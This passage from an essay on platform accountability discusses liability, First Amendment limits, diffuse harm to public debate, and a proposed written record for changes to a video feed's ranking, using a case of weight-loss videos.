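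Companies can also prepare for lawsuits by adding warnings and disclaimers without changing the ranking. In the United States, the First Amendment is an obstacle to liability for recommending lawful videos. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that courts examine a law that burdens particular speech as strictly as one that bans it, so Congress can't avoid the First Amendment by penalising amplification instead of publication. Keller adds that the largest platforms may prefer liability for content to deeper reforms, because they can afford huge moderation teams and smaller rivals can't.

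None of these four routes removes the company's commercial reason for counting viewing time, though a change of ownership or business model might. Keller finds reforms based on competition and privacy the most promising, and imagines people choosing a ranking designed by their church or a news organisation. But a company could technically comply by selling its feed to an owner who keeps the same formula, and competing feeds might all maximise viewing time. Keller also suspects that critics overstate the role of advertising. Shops put gossip magazines by the checkout because people will pay for them, and falsehoods spread widely on WhatsApp when it had neither adverts nor ranking. The young woman might have lingered on the same videos even on a subscription service.

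No single route covers the whole case. A duty to reduce risk is best suited to preventing similar cases, and liability is best suited to compensating her, if she can prove her claim.

### Harm with no natural plaintiff

The same formula can also harm people who have no claim to bring. Suppose the model learns that many users linger on angry political arguments and fills their feeds with such arguments. Each user becomes slightly more hostile and slightly worse informed. If 40 million people would each have paid 50 cents to avoid this, the total loss is $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue over 50 cents.

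That total also leaves out people who never open the app but have to live under the government that their neighbours elect.

Liability law covers almost none of the harm a feed can do to public debate, because a court usually requires an injured person with a provable loss. User choice also does little, since people who enjoy the arguments in their feeds have no reason to change their settings. Somebody has to act for the public, and Cooper and colleagues would allow advocacy groups, journalists and elected officials, as well as government agencies, into the forum that holds platforms to account. But an official who decides that a feed is harming public debate may also be a subject of that debate.

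It makes sense for regulators to treat a feed's harm to health differently from its harm to public debate. When a feed harms a person's health, a regulator can reasonably consider what the videos show, because doctors broadly agree on what an eating disorder is. For public debate, it is safer to require measures that don't depend on which opinions benefit, such as publishing figures on what the feed shows and testing each major change.

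Keller discusses another neutral rule, a "circuit breaker" that would cap how often or how fast a platform could spread any item, whatever its message. It would slow a false rumour on election day, but it would also have slowed the video of George Floyd's death. It would not have helped the young woman, because a cap on each video's spread doesn't limit how many similar videos one person sees.

### A record of the decision

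A platform usually answers to several forums at once, each with its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether the platform was careless, a regulator whether it reduced the risk, and a parliament whether the law needs changing. But they all need to know what the platform knew when it made its choice.

Cobbe and Singh want platforms to keep logs of what they recommend. A log would show that the young woman got 600 weight-loss videos, but not why the company had changed the ranking weight. Staff would have to explain that decision in a written record before the launch. For this change, the record might look like this.

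| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Help people find videos worth their time |
| Metric | Minutes watched per user per day, with star ratings as a check |
| Known trade-offs | More videos in a row on one theme. A version that allowed at most one in ten on a theme avoided this but gained fewer minutes |
| Test results | Two weeks, 1% of users. Minutes up 0.8% (0.6% with the limit). Ratings unchanged. Users with over a quarter of their videos about weight loss: up from 1.0% to 1.3% |
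| Approved by | The manager, by name, on 20 March |
| Review | 20 September, or sooner if the 1.3% reaches 1.5% |

On an app with 100 million users, the rise from 1.0% to 1.3% means 300,000 more people with feeds like hers. The manager accepted that in return for a 0.2 percentage point gain in viewing. With this record, nobody could claim that the pattern was unforeseeable or that the algorithm had chosen it. If the test had never measured repetition, that would also be clear from the record.

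The company could give regulators the full record and publish a summary, as Cobbe and Singh suggest for logs. Mozilla wants a public history of changes to platforms' rules and ranking, and the summaries could be part of it.

Keeping a full record of every ranking change would bury the important ones, since YouTube said in 2019 that it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in a year. A company could limit full records to changes in what the feed maximises, in major weights and in limits that protect users. Staff might also write "no known trade-offs" in every record, so a regulator would need to compare some records with the logs and the original test data.

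The hardest problem is that an honest record can become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies have seen lawyers read old emails to juries, so they may tell staff to write as little as possible. The law could counter this by treating a missing record as evidence that the company didn't look for the risk.

The review date matters because the model keeps learning. A weight that did little harm in March could do much more by September, perhaps because creators have noticed that weight-loss videos do well and made thousands more. At the review, the manager would have to look at new figures and either change the weight or sign for it again.
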